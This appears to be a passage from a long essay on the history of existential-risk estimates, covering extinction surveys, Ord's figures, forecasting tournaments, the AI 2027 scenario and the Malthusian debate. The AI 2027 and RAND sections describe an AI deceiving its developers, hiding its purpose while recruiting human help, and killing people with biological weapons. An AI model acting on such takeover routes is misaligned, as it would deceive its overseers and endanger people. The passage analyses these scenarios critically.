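Preventing the famine would cut the total by a tenth of a percentage point, or one in 1,000. This matches Ord's direct estimate for all environmental damage only because of the figures chosen here. The effect could be much larger, or it could be negative if the famine would have set back research on dangerous technologies. Still, a danger that most classifications leave out can matter as much for survival as one they include.

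### The objection to the threshold

In *Endgame Philosophy*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom's definition makes genocide look minor. Their objection has some basis, because Bostrom wrote that the worst disasters of the past were, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

A similar objection applies to slow ecological harm. Each year's loss of forest or topsoil is endurable and so falls below the threshold, even if centuries of such losses leave a much poorer world. Some of this harm, such as the extinction of species, is permanent, but it doesn't count as existential because Bostrom's test concerns permanent loss of the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. Someone who values coral reefs or elephants for their own sake has no reason to accept that as the only permanent loss that matters.

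Defenders can reply that giving some evils their own narrow category doesn't imply that the others are minor. A researcher who studies only fatal diseases need not think blindness trivial. Bostrom said that an endurable disaster may be extremely horrible, and Ord called extreme climate change an unparalleled tragedy even where he expected humanity to survive it. This is a good answer to the objection that the definition itself belittles genocide or famine.

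That answer is weaker once people use the category to decide what to do. Robert Sparrow, reviewing Ord's book for the Australian Book Review, worried that a focus on existential risk distracts people from disasters short of extinction, which may be more pressing. As with Carl Sagan's arithmetic, ranking causes by existential risk leads a donor to give less to preventing famine, however bad the donor thinks famine is. Ord's risk factors raise the priority of a famine only if it would endanger humanity's future, not because of the deaths themselves.

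The table shows how each work treats the environmental fears.

| Work | Fear and category | Reason | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2002) | Overpopulation: not mentioned | None given | None |
| Bostrom (2002) | Resource depletion and ecological destruction: crunch | Survivors of another disaster might be unable to rebuild | None |
| Bostrom (2002) | Biodiversity loss: endurable, and not a bang | People could cope, and it is unlikely to kill everyone | None |
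| Rees (2003) | Environmental harm: a threat to civilisation | Human activity is changing the climate and destroying species | None for this alone |
| Posner (2004) | Global warming: one of four main dangers; the others are not among them | A catastrophe has to be sudden | None for the others |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | No chapter on overpopulation, depletion or loss of species | Unclear | None |
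| Bostrom (2013) | Ecological decline: extinction or permanent stagnation, if people never recover | Humanity would never reach technological maturity | None |
| Global Challenges Foundation (2015) | Ecological catastrophe: one of twelve risks | It might end civilisation | None |
| Ord (2020) | Overpopulation: no separate entry | Population growth has slowed and farming has improved | None |
| Ord (2020) | Resource depletion: unlikely to be existential | Prices, recycling and substitutes | None for this alone |
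| Ord (2020) | Environmental damage: existential risk | It may have effects nobody has foreseen | About 1 in 1,000 over a century |
| Ord (2020) | Environmental collapse: risk factor | It could make other catastrophes more likely | None |

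## 2002–2026: How the field turned Cold War methods into extinction percentages and AI scenarios

Toby Ord's figure of one in 1,000 for environmental damage was his own judgement, and most numbers in existential-risk studies also began as personal judgements. Other researchers tried to do better by surveying colleagues, multiplying the probabilities of the steps that might lead to a nuclear war, or paying forecasters for good answers. Some people worried about artificial intelligence also wrote scenarios. All these methods have Cold War forerunners, but the researchers changed them and at first made little use of Herman Kahn's plans for recovery.

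### The first estimates and the Oxford survey

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, in his subjective opinion, it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame and showed no calculation. A year later, Martin Rees gave present civilisation roughly even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Because Rees's estimate concerned civilisation rather than the human species, it neither supports Bostrom's nor conflicts with it.

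Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported what a larger group thought. Participants at that July's conference in Oxford had filled in an informal questionnaire, giving their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the median answers for the main causes:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
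|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The median estimate for natural pandemics is a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths, while the median for AI is the same for both. Many participants apparently thought that a machine able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone else.

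Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are also probably more worried than most. They plotted the individual answers as dots, which shows the spread, but didn't state how many people had answered. Their survey was like a Delphi study that stopped after the first round. Respondents didn't have to explain extreme answers and had no chance to revise them.

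Nanotechnology weapons tied for first place, which shows how much Eric Drexler's fears still influenced this group in 2008. Twelve years later, Ord didn't list nanotechnology separately.

### How Ord reached one in six

Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years, not of extinction alone. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained his one in ten for AI as the product of two judgements. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future:

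0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

He put engineered pandemics at one in 30, dangers nobody has foreseen at another one in 30, and other man-made dangers at one in 50. Nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage added one in 1,000 each. If these risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.82

This leaves a risk of about 18 per cent, close to his one in six.

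Ord's total is also close to the 2008 survey's 19 per cent. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Ord worked at the institute that ran the survey, so his estimate wasn't independent. The totals are also made up differently. One of the survey's two largest items is missing from Ord's estimate, and his figure for AI is twice the survey's.

Ord had real evidence for one part of his table, the natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction in each century is r, the chance of surviving all 2,000 is (1 − r)²⁰⁰⁰. If r is 1 per cent, that chance is about two in a billion, so a natural risk that high is almost impossible to believe. If r is one in 2,000, the chance is about 37 per cent, and our survival is unsurprising. One objection is that only survivors can look back at such a record, so they would see no extinction in it even if the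 risk had been high. In a 2019 paper, Ord and two colleagues argued that this bias was unlikely to change the result much.

No such record exists for engineered viruses or intelligent machines. Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 300 times more likely than a natural one to destroy humanity's future, mainly because people can design a disease to kill, while evolution favours diseases that spread. This is a good reason to think the engineered risk is higher, but it doesn't show that it is 300 times higher. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a risk of anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent.

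### Multiplying the steps to a nuclear war

In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used fault trees, as the 1975 reactor study had, to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war. In their model, war starts if a false alarm gets past a series of checks and leaders in Washington or Moscow launch before anyone discovers the error. They took the frequency of alarms partly from published American records but had to judge how leaders would react. Their highest estimate of the annual risk was more than a hundred times their lowest.

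A simpler chain by Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, is easier to check by hand. In 2008 he estimated the chance that a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale nuclear war:

| Step | Hellman's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start such a crisis | 6% a year | Three in fifty years |
| The event leads to a crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
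| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.02 per cent a year (0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1), and multiplying the high figures gives 0.5 per cent. At a constant rate, the risk over a century is between about 2 and 39 per cent. Hellman had three events to work from, only one of which had led to a crisis, whereas Norman Rasmussen had failure records for thousands of valves and pumps.

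Hellman's chain also stops at war. To match Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for existential catastrophe, the chance that a full-scale war would end humanity's prospects must be 5 per cent if Hellman's low estimate is right, but only about 0.25 per cent if his high one is. Research on nuclear winter is relevant to that chance, but nobody has derived a probability from it that other researchers accept.

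The paper presenting the 2013 model also examines how far various precautions would reduce the danger. That may be the better use of the method, because giving leaders longer to check an alarm lowers the risk whether the total risk is 0.02 or 0.5 per cent, although the number of lives saved still depends on that total.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament on existential risk. Its organisers recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions about politics and economics. The participants made forecasts alone, then argued in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts, as in a Delphi study, but they also argued directly and could win money.

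The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would be settled within a few years, but not on extinction by 2100. For that question, they rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would answer. This encourages people to consider which arguments would persuade a careful stranger, but it also rewards guessing the common view, which may be wrong.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was about 3 per cent. Journalists have since quoted each figure without the other. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributed the 0.38 per cent estimate to the superforecasters and experts together, while IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the tournament's estimate as near 3 per cent.

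Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The institute then tried a smaller group of people very concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reported that neither side moved much, and a gap of about 20 percentage points remained. The two sides looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best of these to close the gap by only about one point. Much of the disagreement was about timing: for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40.

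Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it about 9 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated the speed of progress, the superforecasters more so. This weakens the case for preferring 0.38 per cent because superforecasters have better records. It doesn't show that the higher figure is right, since a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about whether it would kill everyone.

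### How the estimates stood in 2026

Recent estimates cover several different events, so a reader has to check what each one is about before comparing them.

Estimates vary most among AI researchers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. The median was 10 per cent, and some answers were as high as 100 per cent.

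The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the panel's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines such a catastrophe as one in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The median expert puts the chance by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly.

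The institute contrasts its panel with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and says he gives a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades. But in 2025 Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

Delphi is still in use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned 272 experts from 37 countries over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. According to IDM, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This need not contradict the 0.3 per cent, because the MIT team set a far lower threshold. A million deaths would count, as would losses of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The experts disagreed widely about their three greatest concerns, and the most popular choice, weapons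 and cyberattacks, got under 27 per cent.

| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of people | 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same experts | The same | 2050 | 2% |
| Experts, MIT Delphi study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
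| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not stated here | Median 10%, middle half 1–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Death of all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |

Hubinger, a safety researcher, gave his figure on social media in September 2026. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as writing "within the next decade". The Irish Times reported this as a 10 per cent chance by 2030, cutting the time from ten years to about four. Writers had similarly misquoted Arthur Compton's earlier figure of three in a million.

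The institute has also begun to ask AI models for forecasts. Harford reports that the models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. They also forecast smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, and people will be able to check those forecasts against events. A forecaster who keeps underestimating small disasters has probably misjudged the large ones too, unless large disasters come about in quite different ways.

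### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how extinction might happen, which a percentage leaves out. A small research group called the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander.

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By late 2027 the agents do nearly all of the research, and the staff find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. From there the story has two endings. In one, the company carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

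AI 2027 is a scenario in Kahn's sense, since the story turns on a point where someone could decide differently. It was written one period at a time, by asking what would plausibly follow, and rewritten repeatedly. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players took the parts of governments and companies, much as RAND's staff had done in political games in the 1950s. More than a hundred people commented on drafts.

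They backed the story with separate forecasts of computing power, security and the speed of research. One of these extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete. In some versions of the forecast, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then all the doublings together, including the first, take a limited time, however many there are:

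d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = d ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10d

With a first doubling of four months, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, however capable AI is at the start. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out in 2025 that the starting point therefore hardly affected the date. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster had fitted a curve to world population that also ran to infinity. According to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), that curve was due to reach infinity on 13 November 2026. *AI 2027* also included slower curves, and its forecast could come true without an AI system reaching infinite ability.

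In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the story's predictions for 2025. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on track. Most forecasters don't publish such grades, though Kokotajlo and Lifland were grading their own predictions. The predictions for 2025 were also the least disputed part of the story. Company revenues and coding scores can show that AI is advancing quickly, but they are weak evidence of whether a later system would try to kill people or would succeed.

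Kokotajlo's median when he published the story was 2028, not 2027. Readers may easily have missed this, because a story has to give its events dates. They may also find the whole story more likely than its parts. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is only 35 per cent. Yet in an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a detailed story than to one of the events in it. The same effect would lead readers of *AI 2027* to fear extinction more after reading about the biological weapons, although that detail is invented and adds no evidence.

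Other critics complain of too little detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, asked for claims that people could prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a computer scientist trained in microbiology, wanted a chain of physical evidence, and pointed out that making and spreading a virus is much harder than designing one. Nate Soares, who runs Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, thinks such details are irrelevant, because a superintelligent machine would come up with methods nobody has imagined.

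Meeting one of these complaints makes it harder to meet the other. Soares's general claim is more probable than any particular story, since it would come true by any route, but nobody can check it in advance. Larsen and his co-authors offered a story that people can check but that is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Their choice is more useful, provided readers treat the story as one possibility among many.

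Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, calls such stories "design documents" rather than forecasts, because their authors draw on what engineers and executives say they intend to build. He has a point about the early chapters. A company that spends billions on automating its research may well succeed, and a writer who predicted this has mainly shown that they know its plans. But the companies don't plan to lose control, so the ending needs a separate argument.

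Writing several scenarios makes it harder to mistake one for a prediction. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* has five, built on two variables, including whether automated research leads to rapid growth in AI capabilities. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, combined both Cold War methods in a workshop with the Future of Life Institute. The organisers started with four possible states of the world in 2030, attached probability forecasts to them, and looked for the policies that would do most to make the better ones more likely.

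### What happened to recovery planning

Existential-risk researchers have not made a table for AI like Kahn's, with its graded death tolls and recovery times. The field's founders also did not build a world model like World3. They mostly studied one danger at a time and combined the results by judgement, which Cremer and Kemp criticise as a simplistic, threat-based approach. Some researchers returned to modelling whole systems after 2014.

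Steve Fuller regrets the loss of Kahn's approach. In one essay for the IEET, he argued that a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. In another, he proposed planning, as Kahn did, for a world that has lost 25 to 50 per cent of its people, and developing the technologies that survivors would need. He wrote that such work is useful even if the disaster never comes, and gave the internet as an example, because the American military wanted communications that could survive an attack.

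The example is shaky. Paul Baran did design a network of that kind at RAND, but the government agency that built the internet's forerunner mainly wanted researchers to share scarce computers. Fuller also claimed that America largely followed Kahn's advice, but it never built the large shelter programme Kahn wanted. Fuller's broader point, that preparing for partial disasters has been neglected, doesn't depend on either claim.

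Existential-risk researchers have a reason to ask different questions from Kahn's. Someone who accepts Derek Parfit's comparison cares most about whether the last 1 per cent survive, and so asks whether some group would escape, how small it could be and whether its descendants could rebuild. But this reasoning doesn't justify neglecting recovery, because if the whole future depends on the survivors, helping them to rebuild should be among the most valuable things anyone can do.

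Two beliefs about the facts explain the neglect better. One is that survivors would nearly always recover without help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), for example, notes an argument that the chance of a permanent collapse is extremely low. The other belief, suggested by the equal medians for AI in the Oxford survey, is that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors to help. Kahn, by contrast, could plan for the years after a war because the bombing would eventually end.

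Some researchers did take up survival and recovery. In the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking refuges where a small group could outlast a disaster and start again. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce looked for ways to feed the whole world if sunlight dimmed, such as growing mushrooms on dead trees and bacteria on natural gas. They wanted to keep billions alive, an aim closer to Kahn's than to Hanson's.

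In August 2026 Luke Kemp and colleagues compared countries by how well they could withstand a global disaster. Australia came out best, because it is isolated, has plenty of farmland and could manage with little trade. At a conference covered by Hindustan Times, Kemp said there was still "no place to hide", since a country that survives one kind of disaster may be helpless in another.

### Whether the percentages mean anything

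Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that forecasts in general should use numbers, and Narayanan even advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. But both object to numbers for extinction by AI, because no one has derived them from a tested method. They argue that a percentage looks calculated, so it lends authority to what is only an intuition. They also argue that governments owe citizens an explanation when they restrict what people may do, and that a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide one.

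A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is only limited evidence that their extinction estimates are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true chance is one in 1,000. There is a 90 per cent chance that none will happen, but there would still be a 37 per cent chance of that if the forecaster's estimates were correct. A hundred such questions therefore can't reliably expose a tenfold error, and extinction is only one question, on which nobody will be able to score the forecasts.

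The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes from the wide range of estimates that forecasters are "clueless". The two figures The Irish Times quotes from her exaggerate that range because they cover different outcomes and dates. One is 30.5 per cent for an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, and the other is 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100. A fairer comparison is between the tournament's 0.38 and 3 per cent, which differ eightfold on the same question. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she couldn't judge that if nobody had any idea of the probability.

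At RAND, where much of this began, researchers have become warier of numbers. In its assessment of global catastrophic risks, RAND (2024) charted threats as ovals to show roughly how they compare. A year later, three RAND researchers, led by Michael Vermeer, studied whether AI could cause human extinction and gave no probability. Vermeer described the work in Scientific American (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*).

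The team tried to disprove its hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It asked only whether a machine could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

| Route | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Firing all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors |
| Engineered diseases | Plausible with a combination of pathogens, but the AI would still have to reach people who isolated themselves |
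| Heating the planet | Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger gases would |

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. They concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as a goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, won human help while hiding its purpose, and kept running once there was no society to maintain it. An engineer could draw this as a fault tree in which all four conditions must be met, but the team did not estimate the probability of any of them.

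Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control could take as long as it liked, ordering some people to make weapons and use them on the rest. This is a fair criticism of RAND's emphasis on people hiding from a plague, but it assumes that the AI has taken control, which is the step people most dispute. The RAND team also considered only extinction, so they didn't address a future in which people survive under permanent machine rule, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

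In 2026 Vermeer said that forecasts of extinction by AI are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on assumptions nobody can test. The Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), which quotes him, adds that his team thought such threats should probably be ruled out. Vermeer did not go that far in his own article, where he called a pandemic a plausible threat and wrote that it is "not absurd" to think AI could kill everyone.

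Researchers can test some parts of an extinction forecast, though Vermeer is right that they can't test the final percentages. His team used the number of warheads, the area of farmland and the strength of greenhouse gases to judge what each route to extinction would take. Researchers can check those figures, and they can already test whether AI systems deceive their users. But they can't test beforehand how all the parts would combine.

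The usual defence of extinction percentages is that people have to decide how to respond to the risk even without them. Suppose a safety measure would remove the whole risk of extinction by AI, but its drawbacks would be 1 per cent as bad as extinction, to use an invented figure. The measure is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 per cent. Someone who rejects it is acting as if the risk were lower, even if they never state a figure. Stating one at least lets others argue with it, as Kahn had said of his own guesses.

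The dispute matters in this example when it is between the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, which counts against the measure, and the experts' 3 per cent, which counts in favour. Raising the estimate from 3 to 25 per cent would not change the conclusion. A reader of Hanania's essay likewise commented that 2 and 17 per cent call for very similar policies.

For many decisions, a scenario may help more than a more accurate numerical forecast. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped them, because they had not considered that people might get that power from laptops and games consoles.

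Some precautions are also worth taking at almost any estimate of the risk. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the strongest greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety, all of which would help with lesser disasters too. He opposes shutting AI down, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe. But in a survey reported in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Because that would mean delaying or giving up large benefits, the choice could depend on whether the risk is closer to 0.38 or 3 per cent, and forecasters have no agreed way to tell.

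## 2003–2022: How the founders answered the failed Malthusian predictions

Sceptics ask why forecasts of extinction by AI, which nobody can check yet, deserve more trust than Paul Ehrlich's failed predictions of famine in the 1970s and 1980s. Some early writers on existential risk discussed the older forecasts directly. Others made arguments that could answer the sceptics but didn't mention Ehrlich, so these arguments aren't judgments of him.

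### What they wrote about the older forecasts

Toby Ord responded most directly, quoting the opening of *The Population Bomb* in 2014 and writing that Ehrlich "got it wrong". In *The Precipice* (2020) he added that people have predicted the end of progress "for so long and with such a poor track record" that pessimists should have to explain why now is different. He also quoted the historian Thomas Macaulay, who had made the same complaint in 1830.

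Before he wrote about catastrophe himself, Richard Posner used Ehrlich in *Public Intellectuals* (2001) as an example of an academic whose confident public predictions had failed, and complained that academics suffer little for such failures. Martin Rees wrote in *On the Future* (2018) that food production had kept pace with population despite the gloomy forecasts. He blamed the famines that still happen on conflict and poor distribution, but he remained worried about population growth in Africa.

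Nick Bostrom, by contrast, cited neither Ehrlich nor *The Limits to Growth* in 2002, and he partly agreed with them about resource depletion. His arguments about learning from error and about sustainability may answer the failed Malthusian predictions, but he didn't present them as replies.

### Soft and hard limits

Ord distinguished two kinds of limit to explain what Ehrlich had missed. Carrying on as usual above a soft limit leads to disaster, and above a hard limit people can't avoid disaster even with every technology and policy available. Farmers already use most of the world's arable land and grow only slightly more food than people need, so the world is near its soft limit for food. But raising animals for meat uses land and crops inefficiently, so the hard limit is much further away.

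In Ord's terms, Ehrlich had mistaken a soft limit for a hard one. Ord thought the disaster Ehrlich predicted might have happened if farming had stayed as it was in 1968. Instead, farmers used more irrigation, fertiliser and pesticide, and planted new high-yield cereals.

People may also fail to change their habits when they could. If food became scarce, the rich might keep eating meat and bid up prices until the poor couldn't afford enough to live on. Ord noted that one could call this overpopulation or the "shocking selfishness of the world's rich". If it counts as overpopulation, then even two people would be too many if the stronger one took everything.

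It is easier to tell that a limit is soft after people have passed it than before, and an optimist can dismiss any new warning by supposing that the next limit is soft too. Ord instead admitted that it is hard to predict whether technology will raise other limits, or by how much. He suggested that governments pay for research to raise them, which might be easier than preventing births.

Six years later, he gave a fuller explanation in the section of *The Precipice* on environmental damage. There he discussed Ehrlich's forecast of "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity", which would have been worse than any famine. He attributed its failure to slower population growth as well as better farming. The world's growth rate peaked around 1968, the year of Ehrlich's book, so Ehrlich extrapolated the trend just as it was turning. The slowdown did not depend on raising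 limits. In most countries, people chose smaller families without the compulsion that Ehrlich had recommended.

### What more people are worth

Most of Ord's 2014 chapter was about the benefits of a large population. Extra people create songs, software and discoveries, and they also use them, which allows creators to serve less common tastes. A composer whose music appeals to one person in a million has 8,000 possible listeners in a world of eight billion people, but only 4,000 in a world of four billion. More artists would also produce more bad work, but Ord thought this hardly mattered, since people can mostly choose the best.

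The harder question is what the extra lives are worth in themselves. Ord found trouble with every answer.

| View | When one population is better than another | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Its lives contain more value altogether | A vast population with lives barely worth living can beat a smaller, happy one |
| Average | Its lives contain more value per person | Creating miserable people is an improvement if everyone else is slightly more miserable |
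| Critical level | It has more value after subtracting a fixed amount for each life | A few lives of suffering can beat many that are mildly good |
| Person-affecting | It is better for at least one particular person | Ord thought the objections equally devastating |

Derek Parfit called the problem with the total view the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a population with a thousand times as many people, each with a life a hundredth as good, would be better because it would contain ten times as much value. Some philosophers accept this conclusion because people can't picture a trillion lives and may undervalue them.

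The problem with the critical-level view is that it can rank adding people who suffer above adding people whose lives are worth living. Suppose the critical level is 10. Adding a hundred people whose lives are each worth 5 to them scores 100 × (5 − 10) = −500. Adding ten people whose lives are worse than nothing, at −5 each, scores 10 × (−5 − 10) = −150, which is higher.

The average view fared worst, and Ord knew of no philosopher who still held it. On that view, whether a couple on a remote island should have a child depends on how happy people are elsewhere, even if the islanders never affect anyone else. Philosophers have shown that every theory of this kind has at least one unwelcome implication. Ord nevertheless thought it "morally reckless" to leave the value of extra lives out of the calculation.

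This undermines Ehrlich's claim that his advice was safe to follow even if he was wrong, though it doesn't explain why the famine forecasts failed. If a government prevents millions of births to avert a famine that was never coming, the world loses whatever those people would have invented and, on the total view, the value of their lives as well. Someone who gives no weight to people who are never born can dismiss the loss of their lives, but still has to count the lost inventions.

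### Giving odds instead of dates

Ehrlich said that famine would happen, whereas Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*, contrasts Rees's estimate with the usual prophecy of doom, which gives a date. In *The Precipice*, Ord similarly denied that extinction was inevitable or even the most likely outcome.

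Giving odds makes a claim more honest and corrects a real fault, since Ehrlich's certainty was a large part of his error. In 1968, after two terrible harvests, a one-in-six chance of mass famine in India would have been a reasonable estimate. But odds also make a claim harder to refute. If civilisation is still standing in 2100, that will refute neither Rees nor someone who had put its chances of survival at 99 per cent.

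Rees did make one forecast with a deadline. According to Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID*, he first wrote about biological hazards in 2002, when some better-informed colleagues were more worried than he was. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that one biological attack or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. He expected thousands or even millions of people to be able to cause such a disaster by 2020, and thought laws against it would be as hard to enforce as drug laws.

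The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017, for $400 (The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*). He argued that people overestimate how likely a disaster is if they can easily imagine it. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that Long Bets requires even odds and gives the winnings to charity. Anyone who bets at even odds should think they are more likely than not to win, though few people would worry much about losing $400.

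Covid-19 then killed more than a million people within the bet's period, and the outcome depended on whether the virus had come from a laboratory. Rees and Pinker (2021), in *Wagering on catastrophe*, asked whether it was time to decide a winner. UnHerd reported that the bet couldn't be settled until the virus's origin was known. The two men agreed that a laboratory origin would mean Rees had won, but they had set no rigorous criteria. They eventually settled the bet using a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which had a criterion and a deadline. Pinker won on that basis but accepted, in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, that this didn't settle the scientific question. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, had expected Rees to pay, though he thought Rees was the wrong man to do so.

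Ehrlich's bet with Julian Simon had been easy to judge because anyone could look up the price of copper. Rees's bet also named a date and a number, but it depended on the cause of an event, and nobody can judge it if the evidence for that cause is missing or held by people with reason to hide it. Rees's fear of biotechnology had already come true if Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but the death toll does nothing to support that fear if the virus came from an animal.

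Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted a clearer test in a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him in advance, and Yudkowsky must repay double, adjusted for inflation, if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) describes the same bet with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 if he loses.

Accepting these terms doesn't require believing that the world will probably end. If money earns 5 per cent a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $180 over twelve years. Yudkowsky repays $200 only if the world survives, so he breaks even if its chance of surviving is 180 ÷ 200, or 90 per cent. Colburn's money has less than four years to grow, so he breaks even at only about 60 per cent. If humans are still here in 2030, that will therefore count more against Colburn's forecast than against Yudkowsky's.

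### When people can't learn from mistakes

Bostrom argued in 2002 that people have learned to manage dangers by trial and error. They have faced wild animals, plagues, car accidents and reactor failures many times, and the survivors have drawn lessons from them. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. He concluded that people need the foresight to anticipate new threats and must be willing to pay for prevention in advance, even if it requires some moral sacrifice.

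Food shortages are on the other side of this division. Governments and farmers can survive a bad harvest, learn from it, and change their policies and crops before the next one. So avoiding the famines Ehrlich predicted is weak evidence that people could avoid a disaster they had only one chance to prevent. To this extent, Bostrom has an answer to the comparison with the 1970s.

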